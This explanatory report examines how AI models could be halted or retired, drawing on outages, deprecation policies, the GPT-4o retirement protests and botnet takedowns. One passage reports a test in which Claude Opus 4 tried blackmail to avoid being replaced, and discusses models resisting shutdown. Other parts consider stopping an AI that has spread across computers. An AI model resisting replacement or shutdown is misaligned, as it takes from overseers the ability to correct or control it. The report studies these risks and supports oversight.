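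Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI confined to data centers would be relatively straightforward technically. They are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread across personal computers. For that case, they suggest more research into cyberweapons, electromagnetic pulses and shutting down parts of the electrical grid. These methods raise many of the same problems that Vermeer found.

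## What do outages show about a sudden halt?

AI services sometimes stop by accident, though nobody has cut the power to a widely used AI model to see what would happen. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a page that tracks users' complaints, lists 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to September 3, 2026. They averaged about an hour each and totaled 22 and a half hours.

Economists would call such an outage a natural experiment. It is normally hard to tell how much people depend on a model, because heavy users differ from light users in many other ways, and anyone may use it less on a quiet day. An outage takes the model away from all of them at a moment unconnected with what they were doing. If something else changes at that moment, such as the volume of share trading, the loss of the model is the likely reason. (This reasoning fails if the users caused the outage themselves by overloading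 the service.)

An ordered halt can be limited to certain models, while an outage can take down everything a company offers. The June 2026 suspension stopped two of Anthropic's models and left its others running. Users usually expect an outage to end the same day, so they may just wait. Engineers are also trying to bring the model back during an outage, so nobody checks that every copy has stopped.

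### The failure of December 11, 2024

At 3:16pm Pacific time on December 11, 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video generator Sora all began to fail. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the cause was a new monitoring program the company had installed to make its services more reliable.

OpenAI uses a system called Kubernetes to manage hundreds of clusters of servers. In each cluster, a control plane handles the administration, such as starting and stopping programs, and a data plane does the actual work, including inference. The monitoring program made every server send demanding requests to the control plane, and each request took more effort in a larger cluster. If a cluster has N servers and the effort per request is proportional to N, the total load is proportional to

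N × N = N²

OpenAI had tried the program on a test cluster the day before and seen no problems. But a cluster ten times as large would put 100 times the load on its control plane.

The data plane can run largely without the control plane, but OpenAI's programs needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Each server kept a temporary copy of the addresses, which hid the problem while OpenAI deployed the monitoring program to more clusters. Over the next 20 minutes the copies expired, and the programs could no longer find one another.

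Engineers had identified the cause by 3:16pm, the minute customers began to notice. To remove the monitoring program they needed the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control planes, and giving the control planes more computing power, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36pm, 80 minutes after the engineers had found the cause. In some of the others, many programs tried to download files at once, which slowed the recovery. ChatGPT was fully back at 7:01pm and the API at 7:38pm.

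An engineer would normally use the same control plane to unload a model. In the worst-affected clusters, OpenAI might have been unable to unload one this way for over an hour, and would have had to cut the network or the power instead. The chips may have kept the weights in memory throughout the outage, since the service failed because programs could not locate one another.

OpenAI promised to build "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the control plane that works in any circumstances. A developer that wants to be able to halt a model at any time needs the same kind of access. More encouragingly, the mistaken change behind the outage reached all of OpenAI's clusters in 29 minutes, so an order to unload a model could presumably reach them at least as fast.

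### The failure of June 10, 2025

Six months later, many of OpenAI's servers lost their network connections. A daily update to the operating system had restarted a program that manages connections. The restart conflicted with OpenAI's own networking software and erased the servers' routes, which specify where to send data.

The outage began at 11:36pm Pacific time on June 9. At 1:45am, OpenAI reported an error rate of about 5% while rebalancing work across its remaining capacity. Errors later peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API. The company again lacked an emergency tool, this time for reconnecting servers, so engineers had to reinstall the system on the affected machines. The API recovered fully at 12:30pm, and the last problems ended at 3pm, more than 15 hours after the start. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, saw the outage's length as a sign of a fault in OpenAI's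 own systems, because engineers can often fix a simple overload within hours.

Even at the peak, about two-thirds of ChatGPT requests succeeded. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.35, the chance that three attempts in a row all fail is

0.35³ ≈ 0.043

About 96% of users willing to try three times would therefore get an answer. The true figure was probably lower, because a user might keep reaching the same overloaded group of servers. Still, a developer that shut down a third of a model's copies would mostly just delay users' answers.

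### Dependencies that rivals share

In the fall of 2025, three failures at other companies disrupted services that seemed to have little to do with one another.

| Date | What failed | Some of the services it disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| October 20 | Amazon's automatic system for managing addresses deleted the address of a widely used database service in Northern Virginia | The AI search engine Perplexity, Snapchat, Signal, Venmo |
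| October 29 | Microsoft made a faulty change to Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic | Microsoft 365, Xbox, Alaska Airlines' website |
| November 18 | A file that Cloudflare used to recognize bots grew too large and crashed its traffic software | ChatGPT, Claude, the social network X |

OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but both routed visitors to their websites through Cloudflare's network, which filtered out attacks and unwanted bots. When Cloudflare failed, visitors to either site could get an error message even if the models were working normally. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) recall in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* that news coverage of the outage highlighted how much workers had come to rely on language models.

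A shared supplier like Cloudflare could therefore cut off access to the websites of two rival chatbots at once. That would be a poor way to stop a model, since it would also block many unrelated websites and leave other ways to reach the model.

### Three chatbots on one morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026. The table combines details from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

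| Service | Start (UTC) | End | Stated cause | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" | The website, the API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| Grok | 13:30 | About three and a half hours later for some services | An outage at a data center in Memphis | The web and phone apps, two regional APIs, and Grok on X |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error | Access for some users on several platforms |

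For 34 minutes, all three companies had problems at once. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three companies to have one at the same time. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare reported no major failures at the time, so customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock may have kept their access. Neither Xinhua nor CircleID lists OpenAI's API among the services that failed.

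The companies named no common cause, but the Claude and Grok outages may have shared one. SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage. In June, Constantin (2026) had reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed.

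Some arithmetic makes a shared cause look more likely. ChatGPT's 22.5 hours of trouble a year, by Outage.Report's count, amount to about 0.26% of the time. Suppose that Claude and Grok have the same record and that all three fail independently. They would then all be down together for

0.0026³ × 1 year ≈ half a second a year

Two such services would be down together for about three and a half minutes a year, so one 34-minute overlap every ten years would be unsurprising. If a single fault in Memphis stopped both Claude and Grok, a coincidence of that sort is enough to explain the morning's outages. The real chance of an overlap is higher, because engineers tend to make changes, and users tend to be busy, during the same working hours. A company that pays for two AI suppliers in case one fails should still ask whose data centers each one uses.

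Two other failures in 2026 affected only OpenAI. Pavithran's *ChatGPT down in UAE* reports that an outage on July 25 affected ChatGPT users and developers using its API in the United States, Europe, Asia and the United Arab Emirates. On November 25, errors affected ChatGPT conversations, the web version of Codex and ChatGPT Work for 4 hours and 24 minutes. They lasted longer than the Claude outage in September but were milder, since IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) never rated them worse than "some users report problems".

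### Trading without ChatGPT

Several studies have used outages to measure how people were using the model. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined US share trading during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. The outages fell on different days and at different times, so ordinary daily trading patterns are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers also checked the news for other services that had failed at the same time.

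Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level during ChatGPT outages, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an account of the research from the researchers' university. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage. If ChatGPT had been placing the orders, trading should have dropped immediately, so investors were more likely using it to digest information. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news, which fits this explanation. It was also larger among institutional investors than among individuals. Prices also moved less during the outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading.

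Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares individual investors' trading in five-minute periods inside and outside eight ChatGPT outages. During outages, their trading volume was 5.6% lower and they made 6.3% fewer trades. These results held when the analysis left out days with company news and outages shorter than 30 minutes. Eight outages is a small sample, however, and the study cannot show what any particular investor was using ChatGPT for. It also describes 2023, when ChatGPT had fewer serious rivals.

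If these estimates are about right, a sudden halt would affect even markets with no direct connection to the model. Most trading would continue, though, and traders would have about half an hour to switch to something else before the effect appeared.

### Italy's block in 2023

A government order is closer to a deliberate halt than an accident is. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until late April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect on programmers through GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code and which records when they change it. Their method compares the change in Italy with the change in countries that kept ChatGPT:

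effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

This removes anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

The best-known number from this work, a fall of around 50% in Italian developers' output in the first two business days, is out of date. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported it in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, but it applied only to software releases, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organization. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change, and releases soon recovered.

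A larger version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced that paper a year later. It used data on more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. On an average day, about 23% of them produced something. The ban raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it probably did not reduce output by much. However, users became less likely to close an "issue" (a record of a bug or other task), with an estimated drop of about a third.

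Newer programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. This may be because ChatGPT in early 2023 often wrote faulty code, and beginners lost time finding the errors. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

These results are weak evidence of what a ban would do today. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of how language models affect software developers, also notes that the period was short. Programmers in 2023 could also keep using GitHub's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. In 2026, many programmers hand whole tasks to an agent, so a halt would interrupt the work itself as well as the advice.

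The evidence on how people got around the block may be less dated. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, the number of Italians using Tor bridges, a hard-to-block way into an anonymous network, rose by nearly a tenth. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that setting up these tools took some of the time developers would otherwise have spent on releases.

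A VPN gets around a national block because the model is still running elsewhere. It would not help if the developer had halted the model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### Four days without any AI

Oh and colleagues studied dependence more closely by asking ten heavy users in South Korea to stop using all language models for four working days. The participants included students, a junior developer, a private English teacher and a DJ. They recorded each time they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterward.

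Some participants postponed tasks until they could use AI again, and others accepted lower standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided the emails didn't have to be perfect. Several were surprised by how long ordinary work took, and an English teacher had to change her schedule or work overtime. But some participants found other people more helpful than the models, and some felt more strongly that the finished work was their own.

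All ten thought relying on AI had held back their skills. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The study may understate the problem, because people who couldn't manage without AI had a good reason not to volunteer. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a programming assignment. Also, anyone who expects to get the models back in four days can postpone work that could not wait a month.

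### Where the users go

Outages suggest that a developer's service has central points where one action can stop a great deal. In December 2024, one change took down all of OpenAI's main products. But these points can be crude, because the control plane, the routing system and Cloudflare's network each carry traffic for many models, and a failure at any of them can leave the chips running. A developer that wants to stop one model cleanly still needs a control designed for that purpose.

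It is less certain that users move to a rival within minutes. Agent software with a list of substitutes can switch in seconds. People can also switch quickly, since they can open another chatbot in a new browser tab, and one participant in the Korean study normally went from ChatGPT to Grok when she wanted a second opinion. Chowdhury (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot* that during the September outage users turned to other chatbots and found them failing as well. But the trading studies found a measurable drop in activity, so some people either had not switched or found the substitute less useful. A proper test would need minute-by-minute traffic figures from the rival companies.

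The rivals also need room for the new arrivals. If there are n equally large services and k of them fail, each of the others has to handle

n / (n − k)

times its usual load. With four services and one failure, that is a third more than usual. If three fail, the last one has to handle four times its usual load, so it can serve everyone only if it was less than 25% busy beforehand. A rush like this could explain the complaints about Gemini on September 3, though it might also be that users were confused about which service had failed.

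How much users' switching to other models matters depends on why someone wants to stop the original. If its weights have a dangerous fault, users who switch to an unrelated model escape the danger. If criminals are using the model to plan cyberattacks, they can switch as easily as everyone else, and a halt may delay them only for the time it takes to open another account.

### Requiring a tested fallback

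O'Brien and colleagues recommended that customers whose work affects safety have a fallback ready. A stricter proposal would have regulators require one for critical uses of AI, much as hospitals must have backup power. Suppose a company uses a model to watch for cyberattacks, and the developer discovers that the model can no longer be trusted. Following a plan they had both practiced, the developer would send the company's requests to an older model, with instructions rewritten to suit it, and the company would call in human security staff to watch more closely.

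A fallback that works in a halt may be useless in an outage. Claude Opus 4.8 could stand in for Fable 5 in June, but it would have been a poor substitute on September 3, when errors affected several Claude models at once. A rival's model would work in most outages, unless the two models shared a data center or network supplier. Ordinary software and trained staff work in the most cases, but they are often the slowest option, and staff who have relied on AI for years may no longer be able to do the work.

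Practice matters because emergency tools can depend on the system that has failed. In December 2024, OpenAI already had tools to detect and reverse bad changes. The detection worked, but the reversal needed the control plane, which had failed. After the June 2025 outage, the company said it was planning regular disaster drills. A hospital could similarly run on its fallback for an hour every month, and would probably find problems that a written plan had missed.

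A user who keeps a fallback model has to adapt their instructions to it and test them again whenever either model changes. Someone also has to pay for spare chips, unless the fallback can run on the ones the halted model was using. If the fallback comes from a second supplier, another company holds sensitive data and there is another set of credentials to protect. The fallback is also usually weaker, so it may make more mistakes when staff are already under pressure.

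McEachran urges organizations to plan for a shutdown, and many will do so voluntarily if outages cost them enough. A company that loses $2,000 for every hour without AI would lose about $45,000 a year at ChatGPT's recent outage rate, so it would have little reason to spend more than that on a fallback. But a hospital's accounts may not include the full harm to a patient who gets the wrong dose. This is the best argument for requiring fallbacks, and for requiring them only where someone other than the organization would bear the harm.

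Regulators would also have to decide how quickly each fallback must take over. Based on the 2023 trading data, an investment firm might have half an hour. A hospital that uses a model to adjust medication might have only a few minutes, so its fallback would need to be running already.

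## Why is it hard to retire a model people still use?

Most models leave service through retirement, in which the developer announces an end date, gives customers time to move, and then withdraws the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight retirements between January and November 2026, including that of Claude Opus 4.1, which had been on sale for exactly a year. But companies have postponed or reversed some retirements because customers objected. If they give in when little is at stake, they might also hesitate to switch off a model in an emergency.

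### Notice periods and forced moves

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Little-used models waste chips because their copies run below capacity. If a copy can answer 100 requests at once but receives only four, each reply takes up 25 times as much hardware time as it would if the copy were fully used.

Once a company announces a retirement, it usually calls the model "deprecated", meaning it still works but customers should stop using it. Customers then have to test a replacement. OpenAI advises them to send a sample of typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost.

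The table compares the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with recent notices from Google. Microsoft resells other companies' models through its Foundry service. The details for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

| Service | Notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least six months for ordinary models, three for specialized ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
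| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Google's Gemini API | 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Requests for 2.5 Pro go to a newer model |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft sets the date at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and sends a notice at least 60 days before it | Standard deployments switch to a replacement unless the customer has opted out. Reserved capacity doesn't switch |

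These minimums are not always met. OpenAI gave customers the full six months for GPT-5, but on October 14, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from the API on January 14, 2027, three months later. Its rules allow shorter notice for safety or compliance, but it gave no reason in its list of dates.

Google has moved customers with even less warning. On September 18, 2026, it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, and said it would serve them "until further notice". It gave that notice for 2.5 Pro 45 days later. Since December 1, it has sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's price. Some programs may break because the newer model no longer accepts certain settings. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 as its most capable model, and will send requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, 63 days later.

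Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model's end date, because one chosen earlier might be out of date by then. A company with a large product therefore has only three to four months to test the replacement.

A model's end date can also differ between channels. Anthropic stopped serving Opus 4.1 on its own platforms on August 5, 2026, but Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock and will offer the model there until January 8, 2027, according to AWS's *Anthropic — Claude Opus 4.1*. A developer may also drop a model from its app before its API. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the Claude app's menu on May 15, 2026, according to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. It stayed on the API for another six and a half months.

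A company can list different retirement information for the same model on different services. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer pointed out that Google listed no shutdown date for that model on one service and October 20, 2026, on another. A model may also keep running after its last public date, because Amazon lets a customer arrange continued access privately with the model's provider, so a list of retired models is a poor guide to which weights are still running.

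### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and for more than a year it was the model most people used in ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app without notice. Willison wrote the next day that the removal could be a sudden and unpleasant loss for anyone who relied on the model for life advice. OpenAI soon agreed to bring it back for paying subscribers. It could do so quickly because it had never stopped serving the model through the API.

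Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised ample notice before any future removal, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI announced the next removal on January 29, 2026, giving users 15 days' notice.

OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred the model's warmth. It had since added more personality settings and better creative help to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

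The February date applied only to ChatGPT, and not to all of it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business and education customers seven more weeks with GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job. The API and Microsoft's cloud have different dates.

| Where GPT-4o ran | End date | Days after ChatGPT dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chats | February 13, 2026 | 0 |
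| OpenAI's API, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest | February 17, 2026 | 4 |
| Microsoft, standard deployments of two older versions | March 31, 2026 | 46 |
| Custom GPTs for business and education customers | April 3, 2026 | 49 |
| Microsoft, the November 2024 version | October 1, 2026 (scheduled) | 230 |
| OpenAI's API, two dated versions | January 14, 2027 | 335 |
| Microsoft, customers' fine-tuned versions | October 1, 2027 | 595 |

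Microsoft's records are hard to reconcile. Its June 2026 schedule still listed October 1 for the two older versions as well, perhaps because only standard deployments had moved in March.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT's voice mode and image generator used a base model similar to GPT-4o and would not change. Stored conversations moved to newer models, so a user could reopen an old GPT-4o chat and get the next reply from a GPT-5 model.

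### How many people is 0.1%?

Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o each day, or 0.1% of an assumed 100 million daily ChatGPT users. That total looks low, because ChatGPT already had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. If half of them used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 350,000 people.

The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because only subscribers could select it after August 2025. If one user in 20 paid, which is a guess, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

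Serving them would not have taken many chips. Suppose that 100,000 people each sent 20 messages a day and that each reply took ten seconds. By Little's law,

L = (100,000 × 20 / 86,400) × 10 ≈ 230 requests in progress.

At 100 requests per serving copy, that is three copies, or 24 chips. Spare copies and busy hours might raise the number to a few hundred chips, still a small fraction of the 23,000 estimated earlier for all of ChatGPT. OpenAI also had to keep GPT-4o running for API customers. So the removal probably had less to do with hardware than with the work of maintaining the model in the app, where each model needs its own testing and safeguards.

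### What the protesters said

Some users objected to the retirement because GPT-4o had become part of their work, and others because they felt close to it. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Users told Fortune that they could not connect with GPT-5.2 in the same way, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discourage such relationships.

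The organized campaign, #keep4o, accused OpenAI in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) of a "calculated breach of trust" and of failing to give the notice it had promised. The campaigners had a reasonable case on the second point, since 15 days is a short time to replace a tool used at work.

In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the first wave of protest and found two main sources of resistance. Some people had built GPT-4o into their professional routines, and others had bonded with it as a unique companion. Lai also found that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Because the posts came from people who were already protesting, they don't show how common either kind of attachment was among all GPT-4o users.

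Some people would not accept even a very similar model as a replacement. In the forum thread *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a user pleaded for a companion called Fénylépő, which the user identified with the name chatgpt-4o-latest, and argued that a similar model is not the same entity. OpenAI had used that name for whichever version of GPT-4o was current in ChatGPT, so the weights behind it had changed several times. Fénylépő had apparently survived those changes, which fits the view that the individual is the character rather than the weights.

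VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* quotes a critic it calls Terre. Terre argued that training on human approval had made GPT-4o prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the model had in this way shaped people who then resisted its retirement. The argument has some support, since OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for flattering users too much. But people also become attached to models with no such reputation. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, a crowd in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, with eulogies and a "necromantic resurrection ritual", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

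### Retired models are usually kept

The resurrection ritual was a joke, but Anthropic could have brought the model back. When a company retires a model, it stops serving it but normally keeps the weights.

Storing a model's weights costs very little. At a typical cloud price of about $23 a month per terabyte, storing the trillion-weight model described earlier would cost $276 a year. Running one copy of it on eight chips, at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, would cost about $210,000 a year. Deleting the file would save almost nothing, and the company would lose the chance to study the model or bring it back.

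Anthropic turned this practice into a promise in November 2025. *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, though the company did not promise to act on them.

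Anthropic says that some users value a particular model, and that researchers lose the ability to compare old models with new ones when the old ones are retired. The company is also unsure whether models have interests that matter morally, and thinks retirement might affect their welfare if they do.

A model may also resist being replaced, which is a safety concern. In a 2025 test set at a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 learned that it would be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the replacement was described as sharing its values, the model tried blackmail in 84% of trials. Anthropic had designed the test to leave few other options, so the number doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic hopes a model will have less reason to resist replacement if the company keeps its weights and records its preferences.

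No one knows whether this works. A model may resist shutdown to finish a task, which it can't do while in storage. The interviews are also hard to interpret, since the answers depend on how Anthropic trains the model and phrases the questions. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. Its answers included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic began work on both.

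Claude Opus 3 is still in use even though Anthropic has retired it. Anthropic announced the retirement in June 2025 and completed it on January 5, 2026. In February, it said that paying users could still choose Opus 3 in the Claude app and that developers could apply for API access. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, because Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing its writing. Anthropic says it hopes to make other past models publicly available again at some point.

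### What this means in an emergency

Halting a model leaves its weights intact, so a developer can do it on weak evidence and restore the model if the alarm proves false. Claude Fable 5 came back this way after less than three weeks. Executives might hesitate much longer if every halt were permanent.

The stored weights are also a danger if the alarm was justified. Someone could steal them, or customers could press the company to bring the model back before anyone has fixed the fault. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it for paying users within days after users complained. A developer that halts a model over a serious danger should therefore restrict access to the weights and decide in advance who can approve bringing the model back.

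There is good evidence that users can delay a model's withdrawal. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it. Companies that build products on a model can get even more time. Microsoft has twice extended the deadline for companies using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, although it tells individual customers that it cannot extend retirement dates. Google Cloud had listed October 16, 2026, as the earliest date it might retire Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers in the thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* asked Google to keep the model, and Google continued to offer it through the Gemini API until December.

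Nobody thought these models were about to cause a catastrophe, but in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. OpenAI then added safeguards and kept the model available to subscribers for more than five months. This is some evidence that a company will restrict a model rather than withdraw it even after very serious allegations, though no court had decided whether they were true.

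A developer doesn't need its users' permission to retire a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February despite the campaign, Google redirected its customers' requests, and Anthropic cut off Fable 5 on a Friday night. Safety exceptions in OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules allow them to halt a model without waiting for a notice period to end. OpenAI chose to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, and users had no way to force it to.

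Users who are attached to a model can still threaten to leave, but losing them would have a limited financial effect. Even 350,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in only $84 million a year, and many of them would stay. Business customers matter much more to a company that earns most of its money from its API, and some of them would suffer real losses if the model were retired. The company seems more likely to delay because it doesn't want to lose those customers than because of a campaign like #keep4o.

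Another reply is that a public danger would change people's minds, though the evidence for this is thinner. Users complained about the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and few people protested when OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. But users got the previous version of GPT-4o back, so hardly anyone lost a companion or a working product. The later campaign is evidence against this reply, since some of GPT-4o's defenders saw the added safeguards as part of what OpenAI had done wrong.

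How strongly users objected to losing a model would probably depend largely on whether they could see the danger for themselves. If the model had shut down a hospital's computers, few people would demand it back right away. If engineers had found signs of deception in a private test, customers would have only the company's word for it, but they would all notice immediately that the model was gone.

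## What do botnet takedowns and pushed software updates teach?

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI model that was spreading from computer to computer against its developer's wishes, but police and security companies have often had to stop other software that spreads between computers. In July 2024, a security company accidentally stopped millions of its customers' machines, which showed how fast one supplier can do this.

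A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each computer runs a malicious program that regularly checks for instructions, often on the criminals' command servers. The instructions might be to send spam, flood a website with traffic or install ransomware, which locks the victim's files until they pay. There are three main ways to stop a botnet, and defenders often combine them.

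| Method | What the defenders need | What stays on the hijacked computers |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the command servers | Court orders, or help from the companies that host the servers | The program, which keeps looking for its servers |
| Redirect the computers' traffic to a harmless server, called a sinkhole | Control of the addresses that the program contacts | The program, which now reports to the defenders |
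| Send an order to remove the program | Control of the command channel, including any secret key that the program checks | Anything else the criminals have installed |

### Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later used infected email attachments to break into computers and sold the access to other criminals. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes a network of several hundred servers around the world, some of them meant to make it harder to take down. In the last week of January 2021, authorities from eight countries jointly took control of the network.

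The police then cut the hijacked computers off from the gang by using Emotet's own update system. They replaced the malware on some of the servers with a file of their own, which the computers would download at their next scheduled update, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Investigators had found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected with Emotet since April 2020.

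The German federal police wanted to collect evidence and give owners time to clean their machines, so the file did not delete Emotet right away. The file first made Emotet report to a police server, and by mid-April the police had counted more than 50,000 systems reporting. The 1.6 million covers nine months, and many owners had presumably cleaned or replaced their computers. At 1pm on April 25, by each computer's own clock, the file removed the entries that started Emotet. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* cites an analysis by the security company Malwarebytes, which found that the file also tried to move the Emotet program and failed.

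Emotet returned in November. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled, and the gang had set up new command servers, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). The police file had removed only Emotet, so criminals still had a way into some computers through other malware.

TrickBot had itself survived a takedown. In October 2020, a group of companies took down 94% of its core servers, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point found that it was the most common malware in May, June and September 2021.

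### Qakbot

In August 2023, the FBI gained access to the control panel of Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to enter companies' networks. It identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected, including over 200,000 in the United States. From August 25, it routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the computers a command to download an uninstaller. The authorities also seized more than 50 servers.

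Krebs on Security (2023) estimated that the FBI cleaned tens of thousands of computers, and explained that the 700,000 were infections over the preceding year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* does not give the number cleaned. An uninstall order can reach only computers that are switched on and checking for instructions. The FBI's order, like the Emotet file, also left any other malware in place.

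The operation had a more lasting effect on the botnet than on the people behind it. The U.S. Department of Justice later charged the group's alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov. The indictment alleges that he and his partners switched to "spam bombs", attacks that flood a company with messages and then trick its staff into granting access. The latest alleged attack was in January 2025, 17 months after the takedown.

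### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, spread by itself through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. It infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Police could not seize its command server in the usual way because the server's address changed every day. Each infected computer used the date to calculate a list of possible web addresses and tried them, so the operators needed to register only one.

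A group of companies and researchers worked out the same lists and registered or blocked the addresses first. The early versions produced 250 a day. From April 1, 2009, a new version produced 50,000 a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domains, and each computer tried 500 of them. If the defenders missed a single address, the chance that a given computer would find it that day was

500 / 50,000 = 1%

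With five million infected computers, that is 50,000 a day. If the operators got one address past the defenders every day for a month, about 26% of the computers would have reached the operators at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰).

The defenders also couldn't order Conficker to delete itself, because it accepted only files signed with the operators' secret key. They could block the operators from reaching most of the infected computers, but the owners had to remove the worm, and many never did. Hadi Asghari and colleagues found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, though the attackers had abandoned the botnet. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have seen little reason to press customers to remove a worm that no longer did anything.

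### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself without needing commands, so it was not a botnet. It began spreading on May 12, 2017, through another Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

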